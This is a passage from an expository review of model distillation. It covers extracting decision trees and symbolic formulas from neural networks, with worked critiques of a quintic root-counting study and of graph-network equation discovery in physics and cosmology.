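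The teacher can label any number of inputs, so one way to get a more consistent tree is to use more of them. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) cites two studies in which repeated runs needed a large amount of data to produce the same student. But more data only helps if the extra inputs are realistic, and a tree that is the same in every run may still be one of several equally faithful trees. A cautious reader would want to see trees from several samples before drawing conclusions from the test at the root of any one tree.

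Trees small enough to read are usually less faithful to the network. In Craven's experiments with a network that predicted which syllables of English words are stressed, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew to 31 tests, the largest size allowed. With the promoters, larger trees barely helped. Craven attributes this to the network giving weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA, because it takes a very large tree to imitate a sum of so many small contributions. One way to improve fidelity is to give each leaf a simple additive formula instead of a fixed answer. The tree can then be shorter, but readers have a formula to read at the end of every branch. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of building such trees.

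### Training a transparent model directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to "perpetuate bad practices" and could do serious harm, and that people should build interpretable models from the start. This objection clearly applies to extracted trees. Suppose that a hospital relies on a network and shows its doctors a tree with 94% fidelity. For six patients in a hundred, the tree gives a different diagnosis from the network, and no one can tell from the tree which six. If the hospital uses the tree in place of the network, it could perhaps have trained a tree in the first place.

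*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which, for many tasks, quite different models reach nearly the same accuracy. When one of these models is transparent, choosing it sacrifices almost no accuracy, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

The reply to Rudin is that a good transparent model may exist but be hard to find from the data alone. A network can label as many new examples as one can collect. Its probabilities also show which cases are borderline and reduce the effect of some errors in the original labels. Learning from a network made the trees of Craven and Shavlik and of Frosst and Hinton more accurate.

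Newer evidence is more mixed, suggesting that distillation can help a great deal but not reliably. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distilled ordinary networks into small circuits of logical operations such as AND and OR, which people can trace by hand. They tried four versions of the method on 20 datasets. The best version for each dataset beat a circuit trained without a teacher on 17 datasets, tied on two and lost on one. On liver disease data, accuracy rose from 59.38% to 74.93%, and on two datasets the best student beat both its teacher and the circuit trained without one. But picking the best of four results after seeing the test scores favours distillation. Each version alone beat the circuit trained without a teacher on only 9 to 11 of the 20 datasets.

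Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of Rudin's case. The hospital would use the tree or the circuit and discard the network after training, so nobody would have to trust an explanation of a model they couldn't read.

### Finding the tree with probes

TREPAN and its successors use only the network's outputs. Boix-Adserà asks what one gains by also using the network's internals, and defines distillation precisely enough to answer this mathematically. The distillation algorithm receives the complete network $f$, including its weights, and sample inputs. It must return a student $g$ for which the probability that $g(x) \neq f(x)$ is small.

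Some rules can be learned from a network's answers alone. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only three of them. Researchers believe that finding those three from noisy random examples takes about as much work as trying every combination. Someone who can query the network can instead take two inputs that get different answers and change half of the entries in which they differ. The new input's answer must differ from that of one of the original two, so one keeps that pair and halves the difference again. After at most seven queries, a single entry is left that changes the answer, and it must be one of the three.

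Trees are harder. Finding a small tree from a network's answers alone is NP-hard, which means that no method is likely to be fast in every case. Boix-Adserà therefore adds an assumption about the network's representation $\varphi(x)$, here the activations of all its neurons together. Suppose that the network has learned a tree that first tests whether $x_3$ is true and then whether $x_7$ is. The intermediate steps are statements such as "$x_3$ is true" and "$x_3$ is true and $x_7$ is false", one for each path down from the top. The assumption is that a linear probe with small weights can read every one of them. For each such statement $S$ there must be weights $w_S$ with

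$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \quad\text{for all } x, \qquad \lVert w_S \rVert \le \tau$$

where $\text{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if all the conditions in $S$ hold and 0 otherwise.

The search starts with one-condition statements, and a network with 100 inputs has 200 of them. It trains a probe for each statement and discards the statements whose probes fail. It then extends each remaining statement by one condition in every possible way, probes again, and repeats until the number of conditions reaches the depth of the tree. A second stage combines the remaining statements into the tree that agrees best with the network.

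Without the limit on the weights, far too many statements might pass, because a linear probe can recover almost any property from a wide enough layer, as in the earlier example of random waves. Boix-Adserà proves that the number of statements with $k$ conditions that a probe with small weights can recover is at most $2^{3k+4}\tau^2$ times the average squared length of the representation. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the running time therefore grows only as a polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it can also double with each level of depth, which would be a serious obstacle for a tree as deep as the one for the power grid.

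Boix-Adserà tested the method on 100-input networks that had learned randomly generated trees, keeping only a fixed number of the most readable statements at each level. With 1,000 statements per level, the method recovered four of five trees of depth five essentially perfectly, and the fifth agreed with the network on 97% of inputs. It probed for about 540,000 of the nearly 2.5 billion possible statements. With only ten statements per level, agreement fell to between 69% and 81%.

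Unlike in the earlier examples, probes are used here to choose among candidates. The program generates combinations of inputs and uses probes to pick out the ones that are easy to read from the network, so nobody has to guess which combinations it computes. The guarantee holds only if the network has learned a small tree, as these networks had by design, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that many networks learn functions that no small tree can express. The candidates are also combinations of the network's inputs, so the tree will be large and clumsy if the quantity that matters is not among them.

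## Counting the roots of polynomials: a tree needs the right inputs

It is easiest to see how much a tree depends on its inputs in a subject where people already know the right answer. A fifth-degree polynomial, or quintic, is an expression of the form

$$f(x) = x^5 + px^4 + qx^3 + rx^2 + sx + t$$

Its real roots are the values of $x$ at which it equals zero, where its graph meets the horizontal axis. A quintic has five roots in all, but some may be complex numbers, which the graph doesn't show. Complex roots come in pairs when the coefficients $p$ to $t$ are real, so the number of real roots is one, three or five.

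Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, asked whether machine learning could find a readable rule for this number from the coefficients. They drew 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and labeled them by computing the roots numerically. They chose quintics partly because the Abel–Ruffini theorem rules out a general formula for the roots using only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). In their view, this leaves no clean algebraic boundary between the classes.

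But counting roots is much easier than finding them, as *A Simple Trigonometric Classification of Quintic Roots* (Pratiher, 2026) points out. The theorem doesn't rule out an exact rule for the count, and *Real Univariate Quintics* (Gonzalez and Weinberg, 2019) gives one that uses the signs of four expressions in the coefficients, $D$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. If $D$ is negative, there are three real roots. If $D$ is positive, there are five when the other three expressions are all positive, and otherwise one. If $D$ is zero, some root is repeated. The shortest expression is $L_3 = 2p^2 - 5q$, while $D$, the discriminant, has 59 terms. *Complete Discrimination System for Polynomials* (Yang, Hou and Zeng) had already proposed a general algorithm for producing such rules in the 1990s. So no model could have found a rule that was new to mathematics, but anyone can check whether the rule it found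 is right.

### Adding one input

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on the three classes, so guessing scores 33%. Given the raw coefficients, a neural network reached 84.3% and a decision tree 59.9%. Combining many trees helped little in a smaller comparison, where a random forest reached 62.5% and gradient boosting, which adds up trees trained to reduce the errors of earlier ones, reached 63.3%.

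Each quintic is a point in a space with one dimension for each coefficient, and the number of real roots changes at a curved surface in that space. *Machine learning the real discriminant locus* (2020) had already treated counting real solutions as a search for such a boundary. A tree has difficulty here because it has to approximate the boundary with a staircase, as in the example of height and weight, and in five dimensions the staircase needs a great many steps.

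The researchers then computed further inputs from the coefficients. The most useful, which they call Crit8, is the number of sign changes in the polynomial's values at its critical points, taken from left to right. Critical points are where the graph is level, and a quintic has at most four. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Inputs | Network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 84.3 | 59.9 |
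| Coefficients and Crit8 | 89.9 | 84.2 |
| Coefficients and Sturm counts | 85.2 | 62.1 |
| All 63 inputs | 87.0 | 68.2 |

Crit8 raised the tree's score by 24.3 points and almost closed the gap with the network that used only coefficients.

Trees given the Sturm counts should have done even better. Sturm's theorem, which Gonzalez and Weinberg use to derive their rule, relies on a sequence that starts with a polynomial and its derivative. Each later member is the remainder from dividing the previous two, with its sign reversed. The number of distinct real roots equals the number of sign changes along the sequence at minus infinity, minus the number at plus infinity. For almost every quintic, the sequence has six members and the two counts add up to five, so the first count is 5, 4 or 3 when there are five, three or one real roots. A tree with two tests on that count would make no mistakes.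 Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub gave their trees the counts at both infinities, yet these trees scored only 62.1%. They don't discuss the discrepancy, but the program probably computed some of these inputs incorrectly.

### The network trained on raw coefficients

The network reached 84.3% without an engineered input, so it had learned something about where the boundary lies. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest that it may have learned a rule similar to Crit8, because adding Crit8 improved the network by only 5.6 points. The small improvement is weak evidence for this. The network with raw coefficients and the tree with Crit8 have almost the same score, but models with the same score can make different mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how often these two agree.

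Their out-of-distribution tests, which used coefficients up to ten times larger than any in training, are more informative. For networks trained on raw coefficients, balanced accuracy on fourth-degree polynomials fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. Trees given the exact discriminants scored 100% for degrees two, three and four. The trees also came close to a perfect score with only 50 to 100 training examples, whereas the networks needed thousands, and the network for quintics was still improving at 5,000.

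Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub conclude that the networks had learned an approximate boundary fitted to the region they were trained on, not an exact rule. The drop in accuracy supports this, since an exact rule works for coefficients of any size. The comparison with the trees adds little, because people had given the trees the exact rule except for its threshold. For quadratics $ax^2 + bx + c$, for example, the tree received the ratio $b^2/ac$ and only had to find the threshold, 4.

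The tests also don't show what the networks computed internally. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub acknowledge that they did not probe the representations, and that these might contain some algebraic structure in a form their methods missed. A probe could test whether the quintic network represents the sign of each critical value. A program can compute these signs for every example, just as it can compute the state of each square on an Othello board.

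### Searching for a formula

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also ran the equation-search program PySR on the coefficients. This was not distillation, because the program learned from the true labels.

| Degree | Accuracy (%) | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3 | The exact discriminant rule in two of five runs |
| 3 | 94.4 | An accurate but complicated approximation |
| 4 | 47.3 | A simple linear rule that performed poorly |
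| 5 | 53.5 | Complicated rules with no clear meaning |

Unlike a tree, equation search could in principle have built the discriminant from the coefficients, but the formula has 2 terms for a quadratic, 5 for a cubic, 16 for a quartic and 59 for a quintic. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub kept the operators, search depth and computing budget fixed, and they accept that a longer search might do better. The failures at degrees four and five therefore show only that the formulas are hard to find with that budget.

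A different kind of distillation did recover a discriminant from a network trained on raw coefficients. Ong and Seigal, in *Neural Networks and Discriminant Loci of Parameterized Polynomial Systems*, a conference poster from 2023, trained a network to count the real roots of $x^2 + ax + b$. They then located points on the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes, and fitted curves of increasing degree through them. They kept the lowest degree at which the error stopped falling noticeably. The result was approximately

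$$b = 0.249949\,a^2 - 0.000002\,a + 0.000015$$

The true boundary is $b = 0.25a^2$. Neither the network nor the curve-fitting procedure was given the discriminant as an input, but the researchers had chosen functions that suited the answer, since the student was a polynomial curve and the network was built from squaring functions. The problem was also tiny. For quintics, the same procedure would have to fit a surface of degree eight in five coefficients, which allows 1,287 terms, and identify the 59 that belong.

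### The distilled tree

For their distillation experiment, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub trained a new teacher instead of using the network trained on raw coefficients. The new teacher had 63 inputs, made up of the five coefficients and 58 quantities computed from them, including Crit8. They then fitted a decision tree to the teacher's predictions, using the same 63 inputs.

The tree agreed with the teacher on 98.9% of test polynomials. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, compared with the teacher's 87.0%. This 2.4-point gap can exceed the 1.1% disagreement rate because balanced accuracy gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. SHAP, a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs, attributed 97.5% of the importance to Crit8, about 146 times as much as to the next most important input.

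The result shows that a network will rely on Crit8 if it receives Crit8. People had computed these sign changes at critical points and given them to the teacher, so the result isn't evidence that the network discovered their importance, and it doesn't show what the earlier network had worked out from coefficients alone. The 97.5% also depends on the other inputs. If the Sturm counts had been correct, the teacher and the tree might have relied on them instead, and Crit8 might have had almost no importance.

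The teacher did help the tree, since a tree trained on the true labels with the same 63 inputs reached only 68.2%, perhaps because of the irrelevant inputs. But a tree with just the coefficients and Crit8 had reached 84.2% with no teacher, so distillation helped mainly by picking out one good input from a list that people had written.

### Testing the extracted rule

The best tree reduces to a short rule: no sign changes means one real root, one change means three, and two or more mean five. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub justify it by pointing out that a continuous curve must cross zero between a positive and a negative value.

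The rule works for $x^5 - 5x^3 + 4x$, which factors into $x(x^2-1)(x^2-4)$ and so has roots at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its critical points are at about −1.64, −0.54, 0.54 and 1.64, where its values are about 3.63, −1.42, 1.42 and −3.63. The sign changes three times, so the rule gives five real roots.

The rule fails for $x^5 - 5x^3 + 10x$. The derivative is $5(x^2-1)(x^2-2)$, so the critical points are $-\sqrt2$, −1, 1 and $\sqrt2$, where the polynomial is about −5.66, −6, 6 and 5.66. The signs are −, −, +, +, which is one change, so the rule predicts three real roots. But the polynomial equals $x(x^4 - 5x^2 + 10)$, and the part in brackets is never zero for real $x$, so the only real root is 0. Gonzalez and Weinberg's rule correctly gives one real root, since $D$ is 3,600,000 and $L_2$ is −500.

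The extracted rule goes wrong because Crit8 ignores what happens to the left of the first critical point and to the right of the last. Every quintic that begins with $+x^5$ is negative far to the left and positive far to the right. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the signs at the critical points, and add $s_0 = -$ for minus infinity and $s_{k+1} = +$ for plus infinity. The number of real roots is then

$$N = \text{the number of } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } k \text{ for which } s_i \neq s_{i+1}$$

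This count is exact as long as no critical value is zero. The curve only rises or only falls between neighbouring critical points and on the two outer stretches, so it crosses zero once on a stretch if the signs at the two ends differ, and not at all otherwise. If a critical value is zero, the polynomial has a repeated root there, which practically never happens with random coefficients. The extended list for $x^5 - 5x^3 + 10x$ is −, −, −, +, +, +, with one sign change and one root. The list for $x^5 - 5x^3 + 4x$ is −, +, −, +, −, +, with five sign changes and five roots.

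The extended list also shows how far Crit8 alone can go.

| Changes among critical values | Roots by the extracted rule | Actual real roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

With two changes, the first and last critical values have the same sign, so exactly one of the two ends adds a change and the total is always three. The rule is therefore wrong for every such polynomial. For example, the critical values of $x^5 - 5x^3 + 8x + 3$ have the signs +, −, +, +, and its three real roots lie between −2 and −1.5, between −1.5 and −1, and between −1 and 0. Moving the tree's second threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 would correct all these errors. No threshold can fix the cases with one change, because Crit8 has the same value whether the polynomial has one real root or three.

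The missing step is an existing mathematical idea. *Counting Real Roots in Polynomial-Time for Systems Supported on Circuits* (Rojas, 2020) uses the signs of critical values, in a much more elaborate way, to count the solutions of systems of equations.

The tree made these errors despite its 98.9% fidelity to the teacher. Either polynomials with two changes were rare in the test data, or the teacher usually misclassified them too and the tree copied those mistakes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar gap between fidelity and accuracy in predictions of medical insurance costs. A linear student reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, while a linear regression fitted to the costs explained 78%. The student missed the network's nonlinear part, which would explain why it did no better than the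 regression. Since it did worse, it must also have copied some of the network's errors or been poorly fitted.

The exact answer was available for the polynomials, so a few lines of algebra were enough to find the mistake. The idea of counting sign changes at critical points came from Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub, not from the tree, which only found two thresholds and put one of them in the wrong place.

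## Equations extracted from graph networks: forces, the solar system and dark matter

PySR had to find the whole formula for counting the roots of quintics at once, and the formula was too long. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) splits this kind of search into smaller ones by training a neural network whose parts have separate roles, then looking for an equation for each part. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the same data. Here it comes mainly from the network's structure.

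### Messages between bodies

Suppose that several bodies pull on one another, like the stars in a cluster. A graph network treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies that may interact as an edge. It predicts the acceleration of body $i$ in three steps:

1. A small network $\phi^e$ takes the features of body $i$ and of another body $j$, such as their positions and masses, and returns a list of numbers called a message, $e_{ij}$.
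2. The graph network adds up the messages from all the other bodies.
3. A second small network $\phi^v$ takes this sum and the features of body $i$, and returns the acceleration.

$$e_{ij} = \phi^e(v_i, v_j), \qquad \hat{a}_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}\Big)$$

The network applies the same $\phi^e$ to every pair of bodies and the same $\phi^v$ to every body. This mirrors Newtonian mechanics, in which forces act between pairs, add up, and produce an acceleration. But training does not directly push the messages to be forces, because it only compares the predicted accelerations with the true ones.

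The split makes the search for equations much faster. Suppose there are a billion candidate equations for $\phi^e$ and a billion for $\phi^v$. A program that can check only the final accelerations has to try the candidates in pairs, or $10^{18}$ combinations. At a million combinations per second, this would take about 32,000 years. A program that can fit each function separately has only two billion candidates to try, which would take about half an hour at the same rate. Real search programs don't try every candidate, but they benefit in the same way.

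The separate fits depend on the network because the data contain each body's total acceleration but not the pull of each neighbour. The trained network supplies a message for every pair of bodies, and the program fits its equation to those messages. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the equation-search program Eureqa directly on data from six bodies, it returned a formula for one body's acceleration that used single coordinates of three others and no distances, and the fit was very poor.

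A message need not equal a force, however. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, and ignore mass for the moment. If only body $a$ acts on body $i$, then $\phi^v$ must turn the message $e_a$ into the force $f_a$, and likewise for body $b$. If both act, the forces add up, so

$$\phi^v(v_i, e_a + e_b) = f_a + f_b = \phi^v(v_i, e_a) + \phi^v(v_i, e_b)$$

This makes $\phi^v$ linear in the messages, so for a given receiving body, $f = Ae$ for some matrix $A$. If a message has as many components as the force and $A$ is invertible, then $e = A^{-1}f$. Any invertible $A$ works, because $\phi^v$ can reverse the linear transformation that $\phi^e$ applies to the force. In two dimensions, for example, the message might hold the eastward and northward components of the force, or twice its north-eastward and south-eastward components.

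When a message has 100 components and the force has only two, $A$ has no inverse, and the network can spread the force over many components. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried several ways of limiting how many components the messages use. The simplest is to give the message only as many components as there are dimensions, two or three. Another is an L1 penalty on the messages, which shrinks components almost to zero if they don't improve the predictions. A third method uses a different penalty that pushes unneeded components towards random noise.

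### Known force laws

Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on simulations of four or eight particles with force laws they had chosen. In February 2026 *SymTorch* repeated the tests and added another option, which gradually prunes the message components that vary least. *SymTorch* says this avoids the need to know the number of dimensions in advance, though it also says the pruning continues until the number of components matches the number of dimensions in the system.

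| Restriction on the messages | Recovered in 2020 | Recovered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 components) | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| As many components as dimensions | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty towards random noise | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gradual pruning | – | 8 of 8 |

The 2020 column counts four force laws in two and three dimensions. The 2026 column counts two message components for each of four laws in two dimensions. It includes some formulas that have the right form but cover only one direction or contain a small extra constant.

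Both failures with the L1 penalty in 2020 involved charged particles. In three dimensions, the network trained with this penalty predicted the accelerations of charged particles better than the other networks did, but the true forces explained only 0.2% of the variation in its main message components. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that the messages contain the forces in a readable form.

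One of the successes shows what the linear transformation does to a formula. For particles joined by springs with a natural length of 1, the search returned a formula that, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, amounts to

$$e \approx (0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between the particles and $r$ is their distance. The true force has the components $2\Delta x(1 - 1/r)$ and $2\Delta y(1 - 1/r)$, so the message is a mixture of the two. Someone who didn't know the law would have to realise that the numbers 0.60 and 1.36 are accidents of training and that the factor $1 - 1/r$ is the physics.

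For forces like gravity, the formulas also lack the mass of the receiving body. *SymTorch* explains that $\phi^e$ can compute accelerations directly, so $\phi^v$ only has to pass on their total. The predictions are the same whether $\phi^e$ computes forces or accelerations, so more data of the same kind would not determine which one a network learns.

The ambiguity can be greater in networks that sort inputs into classes. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) considers a network that computes a simple quantity $g$ but passes it through a complicated invertible function $\phi$, so that its output $f = \phi(g)$ has no short formula even though $g$ does. Wetzel compares gradients, which give the direction in which a function changes fastest. Since $\nabla f = \phi'(g)\,\nabla g$, the gradients of $f$ and $g$ lie along the same line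 at every input, whatever $\phi$ is. The search can therefore look for a formula whose gradients line up with the network's, without reproducing its outputs.

### Choosing between error and length

To choose from the list of formulas that an equation search returns, Cranmer and colleagues use a score. If formula $j$ has error $E_j$ and length $L_j$ (the number of constants, variables and operators, with some operators counting extra), its score is

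$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\ln\left(E_{j-1}/E_j\right)}{L_j - L_{j-1}}$$

where $j-1$ is the next shorter formula on the list. The score is the proportional drop in error for each added symbol. As an invented example, suppose that a program looks for a formula for a car's braking distance in metres from its speed $s$ in kilometres per hour.

| Formula | Length | Average error (metres) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
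| $30$ | 1 | 16 | – |
| $0.6 \times s$ | 3 | 8 | 0.35 |
| $0.01 \times s \times s$ | 5 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| $0.01 \times s \times s + 0.02 \times s$ | 9 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The third formula is selected because two more symbols cut the error to a sixteenth. The fourth is slightly more accurate, but it needs four more symbols to reduce an already small error by a fifth.

The highest score goes to the steepest single improvement, so the selected formula may still have a large error. Cranmer and colleagues list all the candidate formulas for an inverse-square force in two dimensions. The highest score, 0.44, belongs to $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$, which has an average error of 160. A longer formula that also includes $\Delta x$ has an error of 18 but a slightly lower score, 0.42. Both have the right form, but the higher-scoring formula omits part of the message.

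The score can also favour formulas that are too long. *SymTorch* applied equation search to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. For addition, multiplication and converting temperatures, the correct equation was on the list, but the score preferred a more complicated one. For multiplying $x_0$ by $x_1$, it chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

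*SymTorch* interprets such additions as systematic errors by the model. The model may well make systematic errors, but the sine of one of the numbers looks more like a fit to scattered mistakes than a description of how the model multiplies.

### A formula for dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called halos, whose gravity attracts the ordinary matter that forms stars. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how concentrated matter is around each halo, for which nobody had an exact formula. They measured this by the overdensity,

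$$\delta = \frac{\rho - \bar\rho}{\bar\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the density around the halo, smoothed over its surroundings, and $\bar\rho$ is the average density. An overdensity of 1 means twice the average.

The data came from one simulation of the universe, with 215,854 halos. The inputs were each halo's mass, position and velocity, and the network passed messages between halos up to 50 units apart (a unit is about 3 million light years). With the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably after training. Its standard deviation was about 0.01, while those of the other 99 were below 0.00000001. One number per neighbour was therefore enough for the network's predictions. Equation search on the two parts of the network gave

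$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{e_i}{C_3M_i + C_2} + C_1, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w(d_{ij})\,(M_j + C_4), \qquad w(d) = \frac{1}{(C_6\,d)^{C_7} + C_5}$$

Here $M_i$ is the halo's mass, $M_j$ is a neighbour's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $w$ gives less weight to more distant neighbours. The researchers then refitted the seven constants to the simulation data, so that errors from imitating the network would not carry over.

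For comparison, they wrote a formula by hand that adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units and multiplies the total by $C_2 + C_3M_i$. The formula they extracted from a network that received no masses has much the same form, with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. This substitution makes sense because heavier halos accelerate nearby matter to higher speeds.

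| Prediction | Average error in $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 0.421 |
| Formula written by hand | 0.121 |
| Extracted formula without masses | 0.120 |
| Extracted formula with masses | 0.0882 |

To test the method outside its training region, Cranmer and colleagues held back the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found the same formula, with nearly the same constants.

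| | Error on training halos ($\delta \le 1$) | Error on denser halos ($\delta > 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled on the denser halos, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. Although the formula didn't reproduce the network's predictions exactly, it was more accurate on these unfamiliar halos. But the denser halos came from the same simulation at the same moment, so the test can't show whether the formula would hold in a simulation with different settings or in the real universe.

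Cranmer and colleagues say that the formula makes physical sense because closer halos count for more. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight is almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. A neighbour 10% closer than the distance at which the weight has halved still has 89% of the full weight, while one 10% farther away has only 13%. The sum is therefore close to the handwritten formula's total mass within a fixed radius, except that the radius is fitted to the data and each neighbour also counts a little regardless of its mass (the constant $C_4$). Some of the improvement may come from the better radius. The handwritten formula's radius was fixed at 20, and a version with a fitted radius would have been a fairer comparison. The sharp drop may also partly reflect how the researchers smoothed the density when they computed $\delta$, in which case it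 would describe their measurement more than the behaviour of dark matter.

The role of the halo's own mass is harder to explain. For the same neighbours, a larger $M_i$ raises the handwritten formula's prediction but lowers that of the extracted formula, which has $M_i$ in the denominator. Cranmer and colleagues call the differences between the formulas "very interesting, and less clear" and planned to interpret them in a later astrophysics study. That study does not seem to have appeared, nor does any test of the formula on other simulations or on observed galaxies. *SymTorch* (2026), which Cranmer co-wrote, still cites the formula as a discovery but adds no new evidence for it.

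Another set of equations from the same method has been tested much more. In *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) looked for equations that infer $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy that is in matter, from the positions and speeds of halos. They restricted the messages to two components and trained the network on halos from one simulation program. They then edited the equations by hand so that they depended only on differences in speed between neighbours, which made them more accurate. The network's average error was 6.4% and the equations' was 6.7%, and both worked about as well on halos from five other programs that compute gravity differently.

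For galaxies, the equations worked only after Shao and colleagues adjusted one constant separately for each family of simulations, and then had an average error of about 9.4%, leaving out catalogues with unfamiliar numbers of galaxies. They chose the constant using the known values of $\Omega_m$, which astronomers don't have for the real sky. The equations are also hard to read. With $v_i$ for a halo's rescaled speed and $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the sums of its two incoming message components, one of the five is

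$$1.21^{\,v_i}\;0.77^{\,3.29S_1 + S_2} + 0.12$$

Shao and colleagues speculate that the equations reflect a fundamental relation between matter and motion, but it isn't clear from a formula like this what that relation would be.

### The solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained on 30 years of positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from NASA's Horizons service, and tested on another three years. Horizons supplies calculated orbits fitted to observations, so the data are cleaner than raw telescope observations and already follow the known law of gravity closely.

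The network did not receive the masses. It had one adjustable number for each body, which training fitted together with the message function. The researchers built in a good deal of physics:

- The network divides the sum of a body's messages by the body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and it is what makes the number a mass.
- The message from one body to another is exactly the opposite of the message in return, which is Newton's third law.
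- The network receives only relative positions, and the researchers rotated the whole system at random during training, so no place or direction in space is special.
- The inputs and outputs are in spherical coordinates, which separate distance from direction, and the sizes of distances and forces are on logarithmic scales.

The equation search was also made easier by giving it the distance between two bodies as an input and limiting it to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The method still had to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses, as well as the masses themselves and the strength of gravity.

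After testing over a hundred million formulas, PySR gave the highest score to

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

which is Newton's law. (The vector $\vec r$ has length $r$, so the force falls with the square of the distance.) The network's orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months, and those computed with the formula were more accurate.

The masses the network learned were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the message function with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the error to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect others, such as small moons. This is expected because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and shows only in its pull on its neighbours. The data therefore contained little information about these masses, and the formula could make better use of it than the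 network could.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that this work did not discover a new law. They present the result as evidence that the method could find unknown laws, though they think any such discovery requires some prior assumptions. They also recommend treating the formulas on PySR's list as candidates for further experiments, because a different scoring rule could rank another formula first.

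### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work recovers known laws in harder settings. A network that adds up messages from pairs has no obvious way to represent a force that depends on three bodies. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses a network that learns the system's potential energy. Equation search recovered the Axilrod–Teller law, a known three-body interaction in which the angles between the bodies matter, from simulated motion. The coefficient of the angular term was 3.02 in one run and 3.01 in another, compared with 3 in the law. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) aimed to recover the exact update rule of a standard method for simulating physical quantities on a grid.

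*SymTorch* studied the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so tiny errors grow quickly. The paper mixed the three variables into ten measurements and trained a network to compress these back to three numbers and predict how they change. The extracted equations reproduced the system's typical motion but not Lorenz's equations, because the network had learned its own coordinates. On new data from the trajectory used in training, the equations' squared error was about twice the network's (15.65 against 8.18). But they generalized better, as in the dark matter example, and were much more accurate than the network on 200 trajectories with other starting points.

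*Graph Symbolic Distillation*, from November 2026, comes closest to new science. A program chooses the steps of the graph network, including whether it combines messages by their sum, average, maximum or minimum. The method then turns the network into formulas. The shortest formulas lose much of the network's accuracy, as the table shows for two of the three problems. In the table, "direct search" means searching for equations in summary quantities without using a network.

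| Quantity predicted | Error of short distilled formula | Error of direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when a molecule dissolves in water (kcal/mol) | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Energy with which a molecule binds to a metal surface (eV) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For binding to metals, the longer distilled model had an error of only 0.21 eV, so the short formula leaves out most of what the network had learned. The short formulas are hardly more accurate than direct search. Their advantage is that they show which atoms matter and how the atoms are connected, information that the summary quantities lose by averaging. For example, the formula for dissolving takes the highest score in each atom's neighbourhood, which suggests that adding a polar group (one with an uneven electric charge) helps more in a part of the molecule that has none than beside an existing one. Chemists could test this, but *Graph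 Symbolic Distillation* offers it only as a hypothesis.

### How much the architecture supplies

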